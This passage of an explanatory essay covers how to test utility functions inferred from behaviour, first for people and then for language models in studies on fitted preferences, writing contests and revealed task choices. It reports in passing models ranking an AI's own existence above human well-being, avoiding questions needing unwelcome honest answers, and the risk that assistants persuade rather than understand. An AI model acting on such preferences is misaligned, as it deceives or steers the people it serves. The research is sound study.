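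The forecast wasn't quite blind. The last survey took place in November 1999 and the first draft of the paper dates from April 2002, so the results existed while the researchers were making their modelling choices. They also assumed that parents treat a peso of subsidy the same as a peso of a child's wages. Another team, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, dropped this assumption, but to do so they needed data from families already receiving the subsidy.

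A subsidy also resembles the umbrella bonus. Once the model has learned how parents respond to a peso, the subsidy adds a known amount to one option, and many wrong reward functions would predict its effect correctly. Todd and Wolpin also simulated other policies, including a bonus for finishing junior secondary school and a payment with no attendance requirement, but the experiment supports those forecasts less than it supports their forecasts for a somewhat larger or smaller subsidy.

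The model's predictive success also doesn't show that the parents' choices serve what they care about. A mother might send her son to work because she wrongly thinks that school won't raise his earnings. She could respond to the subsidy exactly as the model predicts and still change her mind if she learned that school would raise them.

### Correcting a false belief

The third test is to tell people the truth and see whether they respond as the inferred function predicts. Steinhardt and Evans offered three explanations for why someone might take an ineffective drug, and correcting her mistakes can help show which is right. If she thinks the drug works, evidence that it doesn't should make her stop. If she picked up the wrong pill, showing her the packet should make her stop. If she takes it for the side effects, she will keep taking it after both corrections.

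An analyst who corrects a person's belief to see whether her behaviour changes has to check that she accepts the correction. Maya's boss may assure her that promotion doesn't depend on staying late, but she may reasonably ignore this, since bosses may say it even when it isn't true. If she keeps staying late in the hope of promotion, an analyst who concludes that she loves the work has again mistaken the effect of a belief for a value, this time with more confidence. He could check whether her belief has changed by asking her to predict who will get the next promotion.

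Someone can also know all the facts and still act from habit or compulsion. A smoker who accepts the medical evidence and smokes anyway passes this test, whether or not he values smoking.

### Repeating the inference

The fourth test is to ask again in a different format or at another time. The analyst might ask Maya how much pay she would give up to leave at half past five, and a month later how much extra she would want for staying until nine. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers would have failed this test, because they picked one bet but put a higher price on the other.

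Some disagreement is just noise. For a choice that a person makes with probability p on n occasions, the standard error of the fitted utility difference is about

σ / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 of Maya's evenings and p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.25 σ. Two estimates, each from 100 evenings, can differ by 0.7 σ by chance, so results of 1.4 σ and 0.9 σ may well agree, while 1.4 σ and 0.4 σ probably don't. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is right, because people can give the same respectable answer in every format.

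The fifth test is to run a different behavioural model on the same data. In the case of Alice, the procrastinator, an analyst who ran both models after six days would have seen that only one implied she didn't care about her task, and would have known not to rely on that conclusion.

According to one model, Maya might like working in the evening. According to another, she might waste her afternoons and regret it. She wants the work done in either case, so an assistant can fetch the files she needs, but it shouldn't schedule her evenings until it knows more.

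The analyst can also vary less obvious assumptions. Economists often identify a reward function by fixing the reward of one action in each situation, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits perfectly. Refitting the model with a different value shows which conclusions depend on that choice.

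No list of rival models is complete. Skalse and Abate point out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. If every model on the list leaves out the colleague who pressures Maya to stay, the models can agree and still be wrong about what she values.

### Asking the person

In the sixth test, the analyst asks the person whether she stands by the inferred utility function, after putting it into plain sentences, explaining how an assistant would act on it, and giving her the relevant facts and some time to think. This can expose mistakes that the earlier tests miss, because people often know that they regret something they reliably do.

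People may also accept a description of their values that is plainly wrong. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people for their moral opinions on a paper survey, then used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

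Suppose Maya would accept a correct description of her values 90% of the time and an incorrect one 60% of the time. If the analyst is initially 50% confident in his description, her "yes" raises his confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. He could do better by mixing his description with three plausible decoys and asking her to pick the one that fits. If she would pick his description 90% of the time when it is correct and 25% of the time, by chance, when it is incorrect, her choice of his description raises his confidence to about 78%.

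In the seventh test, the analyst works out which of the outcomes an assistant could bring about the function ranks highest, and shows it to Maya. She has gone home one evening a week throughout her record, so the record doesn't show how she would feel about never doing so. But a function that adds 1.4 for every evening at work will rank a year with no free evenings above all others. She would probably object at once. Showing her a typical week wouldn't have revealed the problem, because mistakes in a function often matter most at the extremes an assistant would aim for.

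People can notice that an outcome is wrong without knowing why. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot arm show people the movement it had calculated to be best, then asked them for demonstrations to correct it. The participants often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn.

An inferred utility function can identify the outcome a person values most but misrank the others. A film service whose function correctly ranks thrillers as a user's favourite genre would pass a test that checks only the top choice, but would recommend something she hates once it ran out of thrillers.

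### What counts as reflection?

Steinhardt and Evans describe the reason for asking for a person's considered view, which is that people tend to choose more in line with their true values when they put more resources into a decision. They might think for longer, consult experts or try each option out. On this view, an analyst only has to predict what a person would choose after enough reflection, not everything she does. The premise seems sensible for buying a house, but whether it holds for deciding how to live depends heavily on who arranges the reflection.

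Nobody can hear every fact, so somebody has to decide which ones Maya hears and when she has thought for long enough. She might give one answer on a Friday night after a difficult audit and another at the end of a fortnight's holiday. An analyst who calls the holiday answer the reflective one is assuming that rest improves her judgement. He may be right, but she might also forget on holiday what she likes about her job. If Maya sets the conditions herself, she may choose advisers who already agree with her.

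Reflection may also change what a person values. Suppose Maya tries leaving work at half past five for three months, joins a choir, and by the end wouldn't give it up. The trial may have revealed that she had always wanted this sort of life, or it may have given her a new taste. In the second case, three months on an exciting project might have made her just as devoted to working late, so whoever chose the trial also chose what she would come to value. It is hard to tell which happened, because nobody can run both trials on the same Maya from the same starting point, and the trial may have changed her own account of what she "always" wanted.

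The questioner can steer the answer without saying anything false. Suppose Maya's view lies on a scale from 0 (she should go home early) to 1 (she should stay late). She starts at 0.5, and each argument she hears moves her halfway to its conclusion. Her friend argues for going home early, and her manager argues for staying late.

| Order of arguments | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
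| Manager, then friend | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Friend, then manager | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Maya has heard the same two arguments in both cases but reaches opposite conclusions. Real people don't follow this rule exactly, though the order of questions can change how they describe their values. The danger grows if designers reward an assistant for getting people to endorse its conclusions, because persuading Maya may then be easier than understanding her.

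As a precaution, the analyst can vary the order, the advisers and the timing, and see whether Maya keeps reaching the same conclusion. If she does, it probably wasn't produced by any single questioner. If she doesn't, "what Maya would want on reflection" has no single answer yet. Even if her conclusions agree, they could come from a pressure that every version shares, such as a profession in which everyone admires long hours. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning choices under reflection into a practical and safe algorithm remains a challenge.

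### Simulated people with known values

Researchers can compare inferred and true utility functions for simulated people, though not for Maya, because they write the simulated people's true functions themselves. They can't just subtract one function's numbers from the other's, because different numbers can represent the same preferences.

EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), and STARC, from a 2023 paper by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, are two distances that deal with this problem. STARC first applies a function c, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as the shifting of reward from one step to the next. It then divides by the size of the result to remove the scale:

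s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance runs from 0 to 1. For a one-off choice, c can simply subtract the average utility of the options. EPIC then gives the same answer, which depends only on the correlation ρ between the two sets of utilities:

d = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

If someone's true utilities for soup, salad and a sandwich are 3, 2 and 1, the distances are as follows.

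| Inferred utilities | Distance from the true ones |
|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.26 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that regret, as a share of its possible range, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. The constant depends on the situation and can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 dishes, the assistant gave the top score to the one dish the woman hates. If the true scores of the other dishes are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the distance is only about 0.06, yet she gets the hated dish every night, so the constant must be at least 16.

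In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short set of questions that would show whether a machine will act well by a person's values. Ines, for example, cares three times as much about light as about quiet, and an assistant must choose one of three flats for her.

| Flat | Light | Quiet | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
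| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One question is enough if the assistant gives both features positive weight and answers according to those weights. If it prefers A to B, it must weight light more than twice as heavily as quiet, so it also prefers A to C. It could still weight light ten times as heavily as quiet, which would do no harm with these flats but might with others. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments.

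Testing whether an inference has captured a person's values requires someone who knows the right answers. Suppose an assistant infers what Ines values from her behaviour and predicts which flat she would prefer. She can check the prediction only if she can tell which flat she would really prefer, and in the hard cases nobody knows that.

For similar reasons, success with simulated people doesn't show that a method will work with real ones. A simulated person has a reward function to find, usually among candidates that the program already considers, and makes only the kinds of error that somebody programmed. Skalse and Abate note that real human data differ observably from data generated with the standard assumptions. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't recover the values of a simulated person, whose biases are all known, is unlikely to do better with Maya.

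### What no behavioural test can settle

All seven tests produce more behaviour, if answers to questions count as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a complete record of behaviour, so Maya could pass every test and her behaviour would still be consistent with hating everything she seems to want.

Less absurd disputes can also remain unresolved after every test. If Maya says one thing on Friday night and another on holiday, her behaviour can't show which answer should count. Nor can it show whether three months of choir practice taught her something about herself or simply changed her. She may also endorse both her ambition and her wish to be at home, and an assistant can't learn from any record of her choices how it should rank them when she is torn.

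An analyst who makes some normative assumptions can still use the tests to settle many questions. If he assumes that the answers people give when informed and rested are usually closer to their values than those they give when tired, he can treat Maya's answers as evidence about Maya's values and check whether they stay the same across advisers and wordings.

### What to do after a failed test

A function that fails a test may still be useful. If Maya disowns the inference that she prefers evenings at work, the building's manager can keep using it to decide how late to heat the office, because it still predicts that she will be there. But her assistant should stop using it to plan her week.

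It also helps to keep several candidate utility functions. Suppose two remain for Maya. Under the first, which has a probability of 75%, an evening that her assistant books for work is worth 1 more to her than a free one. Under the second, it is worth 4 less. An assistant that kept only the first would book the evening, but one that kept both would leave it free, because booking is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 on average. If Maya could answer reliably and being asked reduced the value to her by 0.1, asking her first would be worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.65 on average.

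Merker and colleagues worked out how a robot might choose such a question. Someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. Perhaps she doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps she was too busy with the cup to think about it. Their model gives each feature of a movement its own level of attention:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

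Here τ is a movement, φᵢ measures one of its features, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so, as with the commuters Ana and Ben, we can't infer the two separately from behaviour alone. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are consistent with any value of θᵢ.

The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulations, this method generally recovered the true reward function better than asking about random features.

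The results with people were less clear. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm under three conditions. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a share of the range of possible scores.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed the movement it considered best | −0.016 |
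| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but when the robot had named a feature, the program also gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the extra weight, naming the feature led to a slight decline of 0.017. Most people reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named in its question, but only five of the twelve liked this method best, and five preferred to see the robot's movement.

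The study also left out the hardest part, because the researchers told participants in advance that all four goals mattered, including keeping away from the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore tested whether a question helps people teach a value they had been told to hold.

In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first removed the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. That saves time, but someone unusually attached to the fork would never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter before asking for a demonstration.

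## The same tests applied to language models

A language model is a program trained to produce text. Researchers can ask it a question, then change one phrase and ask again in a fresh conversation, thousands of times. This is close to giving Maya the same three months twice, once with a choir and once with an exciting project, which nobody could do. Researchers can then fit a utility function to the model's answers and check it against what the model does elsewhere.

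The results don't transfer directly to people. Language models acquire their habits in a very different way, and some questionnaires that predict people's behaviour fail to predict the models' behaviour. But the models allow a thorough test of the general assumption that a function which predicts new choices very well will also predict other kinds of behaviour.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

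Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer A or B. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often each model picked each outcome.

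To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and width σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot's average is 1 higher than a coffee mug's and both widths are 1, the model should choose the parrot 76% of the time. With widths of 0.5 it should do so 92% of the time. This is much like the Boltzmann rule, except that every outcome gets its own amount of noise.

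For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of comparisons held back from the fit, while the same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3%. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, less than 1% of the triples tested were cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" as the models grow. Some of these values worried them, including choices that ranked an AI's own existence above human well-being.

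A simple formula applied to the internal activity of three Llama models recovered the fitted utilities fairly well in the larger ones. So the information is there, but this doesn't show that the network uses it for anything except answering questions about which outcome is better.

### Writing for a preferred cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such a ranking affects how well a model works. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

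First they repeated the fitting procedure with outcomes from four domains. Three were about saving people of various religions, people of various countries, or animals of various species, and the fourth was about political policies. A typical fit used about 9,100 answers from one model about one domain. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. Some of those choices were easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one. But the average was still 92.1% for the policies, which involve no head count.

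Next, each model entered writing contests. It had to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a postmortem on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 people from Indonesia near the top of its list for countries and saving one person from Saudi Arabia at the bottom. Three other language models then compared the two pieces without seeing what either was meant to fund.

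If the rankings motivated the models, the pieces written for highly ranked outcomes should have won more often. The table shows how often they did, along with three other comparisons that used the same tasks and judges. It leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
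| "You are a world-class essayist" against "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the highly ranked outcomes did so in none. The instruction also made the postmortems about 66 words longer, while a highly ranked outcome added fewer than two words. In a separate check on programming problems, which a computer can mark, the models solved 57.7% for a highly ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% when no outcome was offered.

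A small effect is still possible, since the interval reaches 53.6%. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons a tie, and counting the ties would bring the result closer to 50%.

### What the controls rule out

The effort instruction shows that the judges could recognise better work and that the models could produce it. Zhou and Ackerman also compared work for highly ranked outcomes with work from the ordinary prompt that the effort instruction had beaten so easily. The highly ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. (That ordinary prompt offered money for a children's hospital, so it isn't a comparison with no incentive. A separate comparison with contests that offered nothing found no benefit from higher utilities either.)

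Small differences in utility between the outcomes do not seem to explain the lack of an effect. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily across the other pairs. Over the whole range, each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either for essays, the only task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it.

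The models wrote worse pieces when winning would have funded something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which shows that the models don't ignore what a contest will fund. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poor work may be a partial refusal.

### Is an offered donation a fair test?

The effort instructions used as controls ask for better work directly, so a model that only follows instructions will respond to them. No condition in the main experiment showed a desirable outcome improving the work. We therefore can't tell whether these particular rankings fail to motivate the models, or whether no donation could have motivated them in a contest like this.

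A human translator might also work equally carefully whether her fee saved one person or 1,000, though she would choose to save the 1,000 if asked. Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the contest with people, so there is no human result to compare with the 51.2%. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction, although the harmful outcomes are some evidence against that.

In a LessWrong discussion of the study, titled *Do LLMs have desires*, a commenter concedes that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task while keeping it realistic. Someone replies, warning that a more pointed prompt would reveal what the researchers hope to see, and the models would act on the hint.

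Results may differ by task. *Value Leakage* (July 2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence may be easier to shift than quality because a model working through many steps has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, a decision that doesn't arise in an essay contest.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared models' preferences with their donation advice, refusals and task performance. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the advice and refusals followed the models' preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. One explanation is that advising someone where to donate is close to the original preference question, since both ask for a ranking of causes, while writing a better postmortem is much less similar.

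Zhou and Ackerman infer from their result that preferences that look misaligned "are not necessarily a safety concern". This is a fair inference about effort, but a model that ranks some nationalities above others could still do harm by giving advice that follows the ranking, even if it tries no harder for the people it favours.

### Models that had to do what they chose

The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and no model was going to be given a parrot. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) instead gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them carry out the one they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

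In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it, such as sorting 20 words into alphabetical order or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same length of output, the models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so a preference for saving words can't explain the difference. The gap was wider in more capable models, although the trend was clear only among the nine that always reason before answering.

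In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. With everything else equal, a model would pass over such a question about 86% of the time, a gap of about 1.8 σ under the Boltzmann rule. They also strongly favoured what Wang and colleagues call leisure questions. To create these, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then had a language model construct questions that would lead to similar texts. The real questions came from Quora. The models also favoured well-written questions, so they may have chosen leisure questions partly because those were better written.

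In this study, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models made more consistent choices. However, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence, according to Wang and colleagues.

Economists pay people according to their choices because people then have a reason to choose carefully. Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task plays the same role for a model. But this works only if it matters to the model which task it does, and that is part of what the experiment was supposed to find out. (In a third experiment, on professional tasks, the researchers also cut off the work after 300 tokens, or pieces of words, without warning the models.)

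Still, these choices determine what the models produce, so they are better evidence about behaviour than choices between imaginary outcomes. They are also consistent with the writing contests, because a model can pick metaphors over Roman numerals whenever it has the choice and still convert the numerals just as accurately when told to.

### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues allowed only two answers, A and B. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested what happens when models can also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose an action in 3,000 written dilemmas where those values conflicted. They used each set of answers to rank the values. The correlation between a model's two rankings measures how closely its choices in the dilemmas matched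 its stated priorities.

When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely. They improved when models could decline to take sides only in the abstract comparisons, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could decline in both, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined so often that few choices remained to rank. In the abstract comparisons, even the most decisive model declined 48% of the time.

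So whether a model acts on its stated values can depend on which answers the researcher allows. Dropping the undecided answers is reasonable if they reflect weak preferences, but the correlation of 0.7 then covers only the comparisons where the model chose an option. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the two rankings closer, and in the Claude models it moved them further apart.

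In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether irrelevant features of a menu affect which option a model chooses. In July 2026, they offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, with each portfolio described by its expected return and risk. Seven models had public weights: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both 2024 versions), Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

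Language models, unlike people, choose words by the Boltzmann rule. The network gives every possible next token a score, which takes the place of the utility, and a setting called the "temperature" takes the place of σ. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of estimating them from choices.

That doesn't make the scores values, because at a temperature of 1 a score is just the logarithm of the answer's probability, plus a constant. Like the logarithmic copy of Tess's umbrella habit, it needn't reflect any reason for the choice. Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the choices followed the portfolios' contents. A 1 in this table means that the choices passed a check perfectly.

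| Model | Rankings contain no cycles | Treats two identical portfolios alike | Ignores an added third option that is plainly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

All 12 models chose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available, and all were averse to risk. But when both options were the same portfolio, most of them strongly favoured one position on the menu. Buchanan and Foster could correct for this by presenting every menu in both orders.

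The third option is more troublesome, because under the Boltzmann rule it shouldn't affect the odds between the other two. Suppose a model picks A three times as often as B, but nine times as often when a bad option C is added. The fitted difference doubles from 1.1 σ to 2.2 σ, though neither A nor B has changed. Such changes mostly preserve the order of preference but not its strength, so a claim that a model prefers one outcome to another is safer than a claim about how much more it values that outcome.

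### Fitting preferences and errors together

A fitted utility function might also fail outside its original setting because it encodes poor reasoning as a preference. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to estimate preferences and reasoning flaws together for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

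The models played three games in which private gain can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. Their utility function had weights for money, for the gap between the players' earnings and for the environment, plus a number θ for altruism. With X for the model's own earnings and Y for the partner's, the money part was proportional to

(1 − θ)X + θY

In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to her but also benefits her partner. For example, it might return 0.4 to her and 0.9 to her partner. With θ = 0.5, contributing is worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 and keeping the token is worth 0.5, so she should contribute. With θ = 0, contributing is worth 0.4 and keeping it is worth 1, so she should keep it.

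Abels and colleagues first estimated the weights from 15 sets of choice questions, ten of them adapted from research on people. In these answers, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, with θ near 0.5. But in every game, θ was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

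According to the paper, people's scores on questionnaires like these predict their behaviour when real money is at stake, which is a good reason not to treat the models' failure as a finding about people.

The joint method allows for five kinds of imperfection: inconsistent choice, discounting of later rounds, looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last move, and random lapses. A low contribution could then reflect little concern for the partner or a failure to think ahead. Functions fitted this way predicted new choices better than functions fitted on the assumption of nearly perfect play. Without refitting, they also usually predicted choices in other games at least as accurately as a benchmark computed by assuming that the model acted optimally on the preferences the researchers had instructed it to have.

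These instructed preferences are the closest thing here to a known right answer. The researchers wrote 24 profiles, such as one that cares only about the environment, and told the models to play accordingly. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, but for the environment-only profile, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. In the second game, restraint can protect both the shared resource and the player's own earnings, so choices there may show less clearly which motive is behind them, much as Leo's choices rarely showed whether he preferred quiet cafés or near ones.

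Carrying over to a new game is a demanding test, because the function still has to predict choices when the rules change. But Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the errors together, so the success supports only the two in combination. They acknowledge that the method doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. The method also relies on premises about how a player errs that are sensible but didn't come from the games. The noise parameter can't be negative, which excludes a player who reliably picks the worst option, and the starting assumptions favour players who plan well.

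### Which reading the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the first of the three readings of a fitted utility function, that it summarises choices. Within one question format, the function predicts choices on new pairs with 94.4% accuracy, and functions fitted to games can summarise play in other games too.

Evidence for the second reading, that the ranking causes behaviour, is mixed. The results on advice, refusals, persistence and transfer between games are consistent with something like a preference influencing behaviour. But the writing contests show that a ranking of outcomes can predict thousands of answers yet have no detectable effect on how well a model works towards those outcomes. Anyone who uses such a ranking for another purpose, such as predicting a model's advice, should first test it for that purpose.

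None of these experiments supports the third reading, that the function describes what is good by the model's own standards. For now, the functions fitted to these models are partial heuristics. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences. Asking a model whether it endorses its fitted function would not settle the question, because Mahajan and colleagues found that such answers can depend heavily on the options offered.
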